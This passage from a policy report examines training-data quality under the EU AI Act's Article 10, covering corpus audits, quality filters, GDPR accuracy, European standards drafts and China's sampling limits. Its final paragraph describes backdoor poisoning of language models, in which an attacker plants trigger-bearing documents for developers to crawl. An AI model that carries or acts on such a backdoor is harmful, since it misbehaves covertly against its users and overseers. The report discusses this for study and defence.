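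These audits do not establish how many statements in web text are false. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) write that they did not find large amounts of false text in Common Crawl that resembled high-quality writing. However, their experiments mainly measured how well models predicted text and did not check pages against the facts.

### Abuse images and personal documents

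Audits of image collections have found material that is harmful even when it is accurate. LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion web addresses of images with their captions, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel searched it for child sexual abuse material. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, looked for images similar to the matches, and used classifiers to find new candidates, which outside organisations verified. The search covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

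It confirmed 1,008 working links to such material or likely examples of it, about one in 5.8 million. That error rate would meet almost any numerical standard for data quality, but no number of illegal images is acceptable. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full data set would possess such images unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

LAION, the German non-profit that made the data set, withdrew it in December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that it checked its list of links against 16.2 million fingerprints and other records from child-protection organisations and Thiel, and removed 2,236 matches. Many of those links were probably dead already. LAION could do this without opening any of the images because it had stored its own fingerprints in 2023, as a defence against people who might later plant different images at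 the same addresses.

LAION's upper bound of 2,236 covers only images already known to those organisations. To reduce the risk from unknown ones, LAION also removed entries that a classifier scored as very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. This removed about 65 million entries, or roughly 29,000 for every link that matched. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended that other developers obtain the fingerprint lists too.

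In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined a successor, CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion captioned images. They downloaded a random 0.1% in April 2025, used software to flag possible personal information, and checked flagged items by hand because the software raised many false alarms. They found passports, driving licences, credit cards and birth certificates. They estimate that the full collection includes at least 136,000 résumés of people with a public online presence and at least 100 million faces that the developers' blurring tool missed.

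A résumé in CommonPool may be entirely correct, and it would be among the most relevant items in the collection for the hospital firm's CV sorter. The objection to training on it is that its owner published it to find a job. Data can therefore be relevant and free of errors under Article 10 and still be unlawful to use.

People can search for their own details in CommonPool through an opt-out tool, but only if they know the data set exists. Removing a picture from its original website only keeps it out of future downloads. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links Hong and colleagues tried no longer worked, but users had already downloaded CommonPool and related data sets more than two million times.

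### How well quality filters work

The practical defence against errors is a quality classifier like Olmo's, which compares each document with a "good" set and with ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what a perfectly trained one would compute. The score of a document *x* is

score(*x*) = *p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>web</sub>(*x*))

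where *p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) is the probability of such a document in the good set and *p*<sub>web</sub>(*x*) its probability in the web text. If a document is nine times as probable in the good set, it scores 0.9. Truth does not appear in the formula. A polished essay on garlic and pneumonia could score 0.9, while a nurse's correct but misspelt advice might score 0.1.

Nait Saada and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether the scores measure quality. If they do, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict low-scoring text better than a model trained on the low-scoring text itself. This happened when the researchers mixed clean documents with deliberately damaged ones, but not when they grouped documents by classifier score. They conclude that the scores come closer to measuring style or subject. Filtering by score still improved results on knowledge tests, so the classifiers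 are useful, but a high score is poor evidence that a page is free of errors.

Reported accuracy can also mislead. If only 5% of documents are good, a classifier that rejects everything is right 95% of the time. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares three Arabic classifiers with human labels. On one set of pages, two of the classifiers had high accuracy but identified none of the good documents. The third, trained on a different combination of data, did much better. An authority should therefore ask how many good documents a filter discards as well as how often it is right.

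Filters for toxic text also discard a good deal of acceptable text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four of these filters on sentences from Common Crawl and had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of decisions.

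The filters' mistakes affect some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual terms used to clean C4 flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while a trained classifier flagged 8.1% of them. The filters also let harmful text through. Among the sentences that all four filters had passed, a separate safety model flagged 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, although that model makes mistakes too.

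Language filters have a similar trade-off. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a strong language classifier to the worst collections in CCAligned. The typical share of sentence pairs in the right languages rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter also removed 77.5% of the pairs it should have kept. For Lingala, spoken in central Africa, the share rose from 8% to 80%, but only a few thousand sentences remained.

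Developers set the threshold largely by what improves test scores. Mohri and colleagues report that one widely used recipe keeps 2.1% of the text in Common Crawl, after steps that also remove copies and text in other languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a French filter that worked better when it kept the best 15% of documents instead of the best 10%, even though the extra documents had looked like errors under the stricter setting. The examples of good writing used to train a filter also affect whose writing it removes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

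### The accuracy duty for personal data

Model developers already have a legal duty of accuracy for the personal data in a corpus, which includes names and facts about people on scraped pages. Since 2018, Article 5 of the GDPR has required such data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever is responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct details that are inaccurate, given the purpose they are used for.

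The reference to purpose raises the same difficulty as in Article 10. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong answers in an exam script are not inaccurate personal data, because the script's purpose is to show what the candidate knew and the mistakes help show it. A model developer could argue that a false rumour about a nurse is likewise accurate for its purpose, because the developer collected the page containing it to teach a model how people write. This argument is fairly good for training but much weaker once the finished chatbot answers a question about the nurse.

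The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, distinguished these two stages in a May 2024 report by its ChatGPT taskforce. The taskforce accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it said the accuracy principle applies in any case, and that users are likely to take the answers as fact, including answers about individuals. It added that warning users the chatbot may invent things helps with transparency but is not enough to comply with the principle. The taskforce did not specify an acceptable error rate or a way to reach one.

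The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the principle through complaints about ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could only block the date, not correct it. In March 2025 it filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The answer also gave his real home town and the correct number of children. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing to explain the false story.

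If no page in the training data contained that story, removing false pages would not have stopped the model from producing it. A model can combine accurate fragments into a false statement, so a developer could meet a strict standard for its training data and still breach the accuracy principle through the model's output. The reverse is also possible, because a model may train on a false rumour and never repeat it.

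Correcting an error is difficult even when its source is known. Practitioners told Wang, Groth and colleagues that they could delete a person's record from a main database but not reliably from old training sets and derived data. One engineer said that retraining "becomes expensive or infeasible". A company can instead block answers about the person or have the chatbot look up a current source, which may stop the false statement without changing the model. In a December 2024 opinion, the Board said that if a developer has processed personal data unlawfully, authorities may order it to erase part of the data set or, in some cases, the whole data set or the model.

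The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR left the accuracy principle unchanged. Its AI provisions concerned whether developers may use personal data at all. They treated AI development as a possible legitimate interest and allowed for some sensitive data remaining in a training set despite efforts to remove them.

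## European standards that are to turn the words into checks

Article 10 gives no test for whether data are representative, complete or free of errors. EU product laws usually leave such tests to technical standards. The law on toys, for example, requires protection against choking, and under a standard, a toddler's toy fails if a loose part fits inside a small cylinder. With a similar test for training data, the hospital firm could check whether its 40,000 applications passed.

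### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985, EU legislators have put the essential requirements in the law and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described this procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. In 2023 it sent one for AI to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards institutes, and it amended the request in 2025, after the Act became law. The organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards in working groups of experts appointed by the national institutes. Commission officials attend to explain the law, but they do not vote or write the text.

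A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can then comment through the national institute, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers JTC 21's work and is coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The national institutes also vote.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to go through these stages. In the enquiry, countries had 12 weeks to comment and vote on the draft, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). The draft failed because too few members voted for it and those members represented too small a share of the population, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which also reports that the enquiry produced 1,288 comments. After revisions, the members approved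 it in June, and in August the Estonian standards body announced it as the first of its kind (EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026)).

A published standard has legal effect only once the Commission has found that it properly reflects the law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. To make this possible, the drafters add Annex Z, which matches each clause of the standard to a provision of the law. A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless there is evidence that it does not.

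The Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act when it replied to the Ombudsman. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), records the June vote and lists the standard as "Not Harmonized".

### What applies while no standard is cited

Article 10 will apply whether or not standards exist. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates. If no data standard exists in December 2027, the hospital firm will have to choose its own tests and defend them to an authority.

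The firm could follow a draft or an international standard. Neither would give it the presumption of conformity, but a published standard would be good evidence of the state of the art, which is the most sensible measure of "to the best extent possible". An authority could use the same evidence against a firm that had ignored the standard.

The missing standard does not prevent the firm from selling its CV sorter, because Article 43 lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance with or without a standard. But providers of biometric systems need an outside body to assess a system if there is no standard to apply.

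Under Article 41, the Commission can fill a gap in the standards by adopting its own rules, called "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance instead and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### The draft on data sets

Two drafts matter most for Article 10. The first, prEN 18284 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), covers the quality and governance of data sets. According to its scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will define metrics and methods for assessing characteristics such as "representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". These match Article 10's four quality criteria, with "correctness" in place of "free of errors".

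Working drafts are confidential. The best public account of this one is a set of slides from June 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), by James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convenes the working group responsible for both drafts. The first two columns of the table come from these slides. The third is this report's assessment of how each part would fit a web corpus.

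| Section | Subject | Fit with a web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Governance of data sets, including planning | A developer can plan its crawling and filtering, but not for each customer's purpose |
| 7 | Raw data, including poisoned and biased data | Covers nearly the whole corpus |
| 8 | Annotations, including poisoned and biased ones | Mostly irrelevant, because pretraining text has hardly any labels |
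| 9 | Release of a data set | Suits open corpora like Olmo's, but most developers release nothing |
| 10 | Maintenance and retirement | A developer can retire a corpus, but models trained on it remain in use |
| 11 | Use in AI, especially "semantic independence" of test data | Addresses leaked test questions, perhaps including reworded ones |

This structure suits the hospital firm well. Its applications are raw data, the past hiring decisions are annotations, and it can set some applications aside for testing. A web developer could use sections 7 and 11 but could apply much less of the others.

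Davenport asked for more input "especially on data set governance and life cycle", which corresponds roughly to sections 6, 9 and 10. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the data set draft still needed more contributions.

The available evidence suggests that the standard will set a process and metrics but no numerical limits. Its published scope mentions none. According to *AI Risk Management*, a page by the Greek standards body ELOT, the related draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the data draft works the same way, the hospital firm would decide how many applications from nurses trained in Ukraine were enough, count them and record the result. A competitor could choose half that number and also comply. Chinese standards, by contrast, contain numerical limits.

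The criteria the Commission will use to assess the standards make it hard to do much better. They require a standard to be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", but also to avoid interpreting the law. Letting each firm decide what counts as "sufficiently representative" allows such choices, while setting a fixed number would interpret the word "sufficiently". Because the standard must not interpret the law, it is also unlikely to settle whether a downstream provider's duty extends to the pretraining corpus.

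Another criterion is that tests be reproducible. A count of blank fields is easy to reproduce, but judgments about ordinary writing are harder, and the inspectors of HPLT 3.0 sometimes differed widely on them. A standard could reduce these differences with definitions, examples and a minimum number of inspectors, though that would make the checks slower and more expensive.

The criteria also call for requirements on the product, not on the company's competence or resources. The standard could therefore hardly set lower requirements for a start-up than for a large software group. This fits the view that "to the best extent possible" refers to the state of the art, not to what each company can afford.

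### The draft on bias

The second draft, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and in the design of models. Davenport's outline begins with how bias arises and some examples. Further sections cover how to manage and assess bias, and how to reduce it and its effects.

Reducing bias means changing the data, for instance by adding applications from older nurses, while reducing its effects means leaving the data as they are and changing something later, such as the model's training or the way the system uses its scores. A firm that licenses a general-purpose model can't change the pretraining corpus, but it can often reduce the effects of bias. So the bias standard could be useful to such a firm even if the standard on data sets is not.

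The group also wanted help with measures of bias. There are many, and they can conflict. Suppose that half of the Portuguese-trained applicants for a job are suitable, but only 30% of the Ukrainian-trained ones are, perhaps because the job requires fluent Portuguese. A perfectly accurate system shortlists 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, so its error rates are equal (both zero) but its selection rates are not. The firm could equalise the selection rates only by making mistakes. A standard could prescribe one measure, or require firms to report several and explain their choice. The second option is more flexible but makes it easier for a firm to choose whichever measure makes its product look fair.

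Another problem is that the draft's scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system" (DIN, the German standards institute, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, web page, 2026). Article 10 concerns bias that may harm people or cause unlawful discrimination, whether or not the company wants it. If the hospital firm deliberately favoured graduates of prestigious universities, and this mostly excluded poorer applicants, it could argue that the bias was part of its specification. The scope's reference to "the context of the AI Act" may be meant to prevent this, and Annex Z could state that the standard covers only part of the legal duty.

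The group was not standardising the permission to use sensitive personal data to counter bias, which was then in Article 10(5). Davenport said this was because the permission is conditional, so no provider has to use it, and because there was little earlier work or expertise to draw on. He asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary" or the condition that other data "cannot" do the job effectively. The answers depend on the case, since invented CVs might reveal one firm's bias but not another's. Help was welcome here too. The permission has since moved to Article 4a, which is not among the articles listed in the Commission's request.

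### An international alternative

Firms can already buy a finished text, the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. European committee members voted on a proposal to adopt the series directly as European standards, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The public enquiry on part 3 ran from January to April 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2025). In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's overview of the main AI standards, still listed the series only under the international committee.

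The series also leaves many details to its users. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics", according to the scope of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024). Part 4 offers a general framework that any organisation can use, with particular attention to labelling (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024)).

The measures themselves are in part 2. One of the simplest is completeness, which in essence is a ratio:

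completeness = *A* / *B*

Here *A* is the number of data items that have a value and *B* is the number that should have one. If each of the hospital firm's 40,000 applications has 25 fields, *B* is 1 million. With 30,000 blanks, completeness is 970,000 / 1,000,000, or 97%. Suppose 12,000 of the blanks are end dates for jobs that applicants still hold. Those fields should be blank, so *B* falls to 988,000 and completeness rises to 98.2%. The calculation is easy once the firm has decided which blanks are missing data.

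A computer can do the same for a web corpus, but the result means very little. Every document has some text, and software typically fills in the web address, crawl date and language. Completeness is therefore close to 100%, even if documents contain truncated text and leftover menus like those the inspectors found in HPLT 3.0.

*A* could instead be the amount of text of some kind, and *B* the amount there should be. But the formula does not specify *B*, and the ratio depends on it. For the Estonian text in Apertus, the ratio is 0.09% if the corpus should match applicants to Estonian hospitals, but 90% or more if it should match the web.

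A firm that follows ISO/IEC 5259 would gain the presumption of conformity only if the Commission cited a European version of the standard, which is far from certain. The Commission has already rejected another international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty, because its concept of risk and its overall aim differed too much from the Act's. International data standards might face a similar objection if they let an organisation define quality by its own goals, since Article 10 also protects the people a system assesses.

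### No standard for general-purpose models

The Commission's request covers only the rules for high-risk systems in Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, and includes no standard for the training data of general-purpose models. The Act also allows for standards on the duties of model providers. Until one exists, providers can rely on the voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. But those duties concern matters such as documentation and copyright, so even a standard for them would not need to define good training data.

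The international committee's work on generative AI is mainly about what models produce. Portail Qualité lists a project on the quality of output data, and ETUC reports another on testing and evaluating large language models.

A model developer could choose to apply prEN 18284 to its corpus, because the draft covers any training data and any AI technology. This would help downstream providers, who could ask for the results when they negotiate with the developer. But the developer would get no legal benefit for the model itself, and would have to measure relevance and representativeness without knowing the purpose of each customer's system.

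### Who writes the standards

*Standardised bias?* points out that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to standard-setting. Choosing a measure of bias or a target population affects who gets a job interview, so it matters who makes these choices.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. In July it complained to the Ombudsman that the work was "dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

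The Commission replied that it is reasonable for companies to participate actively, because standards need industry's technical expertise and companies are their main users. It also cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

These two majorities are less contradictory than they look because they use different categories. A self-employed consultant might count as a corporate member in one and as an independent in the other. The survey also missed some participants. ETUC reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and warns that they may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 belonged to the Commission's four groups, those groups' share of all eligible participants could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the 49 who did not respond also belonged to them.

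Nobody outside the committee can easily settle this. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national institute appointed each expert. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants also may not reveal who said what without consent.

Headcounts are a crude measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. EU grants help such organisations take part. The grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, and cover work on all standards, not only AI. But a large company can pay several experts to attend every meeting for years, which few charities can afford.

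The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude companies that make AI systems. This is a fair objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but not to naming them. On openness, the Commission argued that drafts are not part of EU law until the Commission cites them, and that releasing them early would harm CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that are part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the court did not decide whether this right of access extends to minutes and lists of participants.

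The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, however, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards are drafted.

### Delays

At JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it had also found faults in their level of detail, their scope and the way the standards fitted together.

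CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but the first version may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that small groups of already active experts were to finish some of the drafts. This is a sensible way to work faster, but it favours people whose employers already pay for their time.

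Both data drafts remained behind schedule. The group reviewed them at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June. DIN published the bias draft and put it on sale in November 2026. The data set draft was still under development in July, and DIN's catalogue page for *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* lists no published draft.

EN 18286 took about nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication, including a failed vote. At that pace, the bias standard would appear around August 2027, and the Commission would have roughly four months to cite it before Article 10 starts to apply to recruitment systems. The data set standard would have to enter its enquiry by the end of February 2027 just to appear before Article 10 applies to those systems. Skipping the final vote would make both dates easier to meet, but only if the national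 members approve the drafts the first time.

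## China's numerical limits and what sampling can show

While the European data standards are still in draft, China has had numerical limits for training data since February 2024. A company that offers a public chatbot there must have people read 4,000 randomly chosen items from its training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. These limits support a legal duty that expressly covers pretraining data.

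### From "ensure" to "effective measures"

Seven Chinese government bodies issued interim measures for managing generative AI services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 7 requires providers to "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data" and to increase its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

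The draft of April 2023 was much stricter. It required providers to be able to "ensure" all four qualities, according to the translation by Stanford's DigiChina project, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). In Webster and Toner's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University said the clause might push Chinese developers to build better filters, but she thought it more likely that they would struggle to assemble data sets large enough to compete. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* reports that the clause was controversial in China too.

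The final wording creates a duty of effort, so a provider that takes effective steps complies even if many errors remain. Article 10, even as softened, describes the state the data must be in. The Chinese authorities also dropped the draft's proposed fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. They can still punish breaches under other laws, such as the personal information law. Where those laws don't cover a breach, they can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

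Article 7 does not mention an intended purpose, so a Chinese provider does not have to judge whether its web pages are relevant to one. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The Chinese duty therefore covers a general chatbot but probably not a CV sorter that only hospitals use, which is nearly the reverse of Article 10's scope.

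### The tests

"Effective measures" is no easier to check than "free of errors", so China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote tests. The first set, TC260-003, is dated 29 February 2024. It requires providers to assess themselves against it and submit the results when they file their service with the authorities, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

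Two national standards followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) is GB/T 45654, called the "service standard" below. It was developed from the 2024 document and covers much of the same material. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) is GB/T 45652, the "data standard". GB/T marks a recommended standard, so neither is binding by itself. But the service standard's introduction states that it supports the filing process, so providers have a strong reason to follow it.

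| Test | 2024 document | Service standard | Data standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most unlawful or "unhealthy" content allowed in a source | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Items that people read | 4,000 from the whole corpus | 4,000 of each data type, such as text or images | 4,000 from the whole corpus |
| Share of those that must be acceptable | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Items that software checks | 10% of the corpus | 10% of each data type | 10% of the corpus |
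| Share of those that must be acceptable | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Smallest share a source may have of its data type | None | None | 1% |
| Status of the sampling tests | Requirement | Reference method in an appendix | Part of the main text |

The provider applies the 5% limit twice. It samples a source before collecting from it and doesn't collect if more than 5% of the content is unacceptable. It then samples what it has collected and discards the source if the share is above 5%. (Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes an earlier draft that would have blacklisted such sources.) The provider must then filter all the remaining data. The 96% and 98% tests apply to the training data as a whole.

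How much sampling is required, and what it can detect, depends on what counts as a source. Under the service standard, a source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open data set. If each website is a source, a developer has to sample millions of them, and neither national standard specifies how many pages to take from each. With 20 pages per site, a site where 10% of pages are unacceptable would pass about 39% of the time. If the whole of Common Crawl is one source, a single check is enough, but the overall share of unacceptable pages can be within the limit even if one website is full of banned material.

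The 1% minimum causes a similar problem. No data type can have more than 100 sources if each must supply at least 1% of it. A web corpus with millions of domains can therefore comply only by counting the crawl as the source, rather than each website.

### Quality or censorship

The service standard defines unacceptable content through a list of 31 "safety risks", which hardly differs from the list in the 2024 document.

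| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Prejudice by ethnicity, sex, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damage to privacy, reputation or health |
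| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Medical information that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge, or that is too unreliable to help |

The 5% limit leaves out the two risks for sensitive services and uses the other 29.

Very little of this list concerns ordinary errors. A page claiming that garlic cures pneumonia counts as unacceptable because it is both false and harmful, but a wrong date in a football report does not. The list also omits broken text, duplicates, wrong language labels and any measure of whom the corpus represents. The standards do require several sources for each language and a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign data, but they give no ratio.

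Some of the list, particularly the entries on discrimination, privacy and copyright, would be familiar to a European regulator, but the political entries would not. CSET's introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), its translation of the data standard's draft, notes that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The 2024 document also banned training on any information that China blocks under its internet laws. The service standard does not repeat that ban, but its filtering duty would remove much of the same text.

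Political filtering can make a corpus less accurate. If a nurse posts a true account of how her hospital hid an outbreak and the hospital issues a false denial, a cautious reviewer might mark the nurse's post as harming the national image and pass the denial. The corpus would then score better on the 96% test with the false text than with the true one. This is hard to reconcile with Article 7's aim of making training data more truthful, objective and diverse. A score of 96% mainly shows that a corpus is lawful and politically acceptable in China, and is fairly weak evidence that it is correct.

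The data standard has more detailed correctness requirements for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. Providers must check whether fine-tuning data suit the goal of the training and whether they contain wrong knowledge, and for specialist fields they must deal with misleading or invented statements. For pretraining data, they must assess "authenticity", but the standard gives no method or pass mark. This difference makes sense because fine-tuning usually has a known purpose.

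### Compliance and effects

Under the 2024 document, a provider may assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers in charge of the safety and legal assessments must sign the report. Failing a test does not automatically disqualify the filing. The provider can show that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe its plan for meeting the requirement, and the conclusion in the report is then that the provider "partially" meets the requirements.

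The 2024 document also requires a company that builds on someone else's foundation model to choose one that its developer has filed with the authorities. The company doesn't have to inspect the pretraining corpus, because the state has already received an assessment of it. The service standard omits this requirement, but Article 7 still requires foundation models to have lawful sources.

There is little public evidence on how many providers pass the tests or what happens to those that fail. Providers must explain their training data to inspectors on request, but the standards do not oblige them to publish their samples or results. In the introduction to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), its translation of the service standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given cutthroat competition and the speed at which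 Chinese companies release models. On the other hand, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped to draft the standard, so they presumably think they can meet the limits. (The standard's preface names these companies and the individual drafters, which is more than the European committee discloses.)

The effects on Chinese models are just as uncertain. Toner feared that a duty to "ensure" accuracy would leave the industry short of data. The competition that CSET describes doesn't suggest a shortage, but it doesn't test her forecast either, because that duty never became law. The answers of Chinese chatbots are also weak evidence. Under the service standard's test methods, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and developers can achieve that through post-training. A refusal to discuss a political event therefore doesn't show whether the developer removed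 material about it from the pretraining data.

### What 4,000 items can show

A sample of 4,000 sounds far too small for a corpus of 10 billion documents. For estimating a percentage it is actually quite good. If 96% of a random sample is acceptable, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) = 0.0061, or about 0.6 percentage points

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, which matters only when the sample is a large part of it. Even for the hospital firm's 40,000 applications, the margin would shrink only to 0.58 points. At one minute per item, reading the sample takes 67 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person.

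A provider passes if the sample contains at most 160 unacceptable items. The table shows how well this limit separates good corpora from bad ones.

| True share of unacceptable items | Expected number in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the provider doesn't manipulate the test. A provider with 4.5% unacceptable items would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once if it drew ten samples, and neither standard requires it to report the samples it discarded. The standards also don't define an "item". If every sampled page contains one banned sentence, splitting each page into 20 items raises the share of acceptable items from 0% to 95%.

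The readers' judgment probably adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. The two students who checked toxicity filters for Stranisci and colleagues sometimes disagreed, and "harming the national image" is hardly a clearer category. A margin of 0.6 points means little if another team of readers would have given a score several points higher or lower.

The automated test has almost no sampling error, because 10% of a corpus of 10 billion documents is a billion documents, but its result depends on the accuracy of the software. Suppose 3% of a corpus is unacceptable. A classifier that catches 80% of the bad documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones gives a pass rate of 97.1%, so the corpus fails. A classifier that catches only 40%, with the same rate of false alarms, gives 98.3%, so the corpus passes. The standards set no minimum accuracy for classifiers, so providers have an incentive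 to use poor ones. A provider could also filter its corpus with a classifier and then test the result with the same classifier, which would find almost nothing because the documents it flags would already have been removed.

Even an accurate overall percentage can hide problems in a small group. If Estonian made up 0.084% of a corpus's documents, the same as its estimated share of Apertus's tokens given earlier, a sample of 4,000 documents would contain three or four in Estonian, and all of them could be junk without affecting the result.

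The service standard uses a stricter test for personal data. None of 4,000 random items may contain personal information unless the person has consented or the law otherwise allows its use. (CSET's English translation of the underlying rule has "and" where the Chinese has "or", which makes the rule look stricter than it is.) If no item in the sample breaks this rule, the result shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 4,000 items in the whole corpus do, or 0.075%. A corpus of 10 billion documents could still contain up to about 7.5 million such items.

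### 250 planted documents

For some kinds of bad data, a few hundred documents may be enough to do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. An attacker can try to create a backdoor by publishing documents that contain the trigger and waiting for developers to crawl them. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training corpus, which would make large models very hard to attack.

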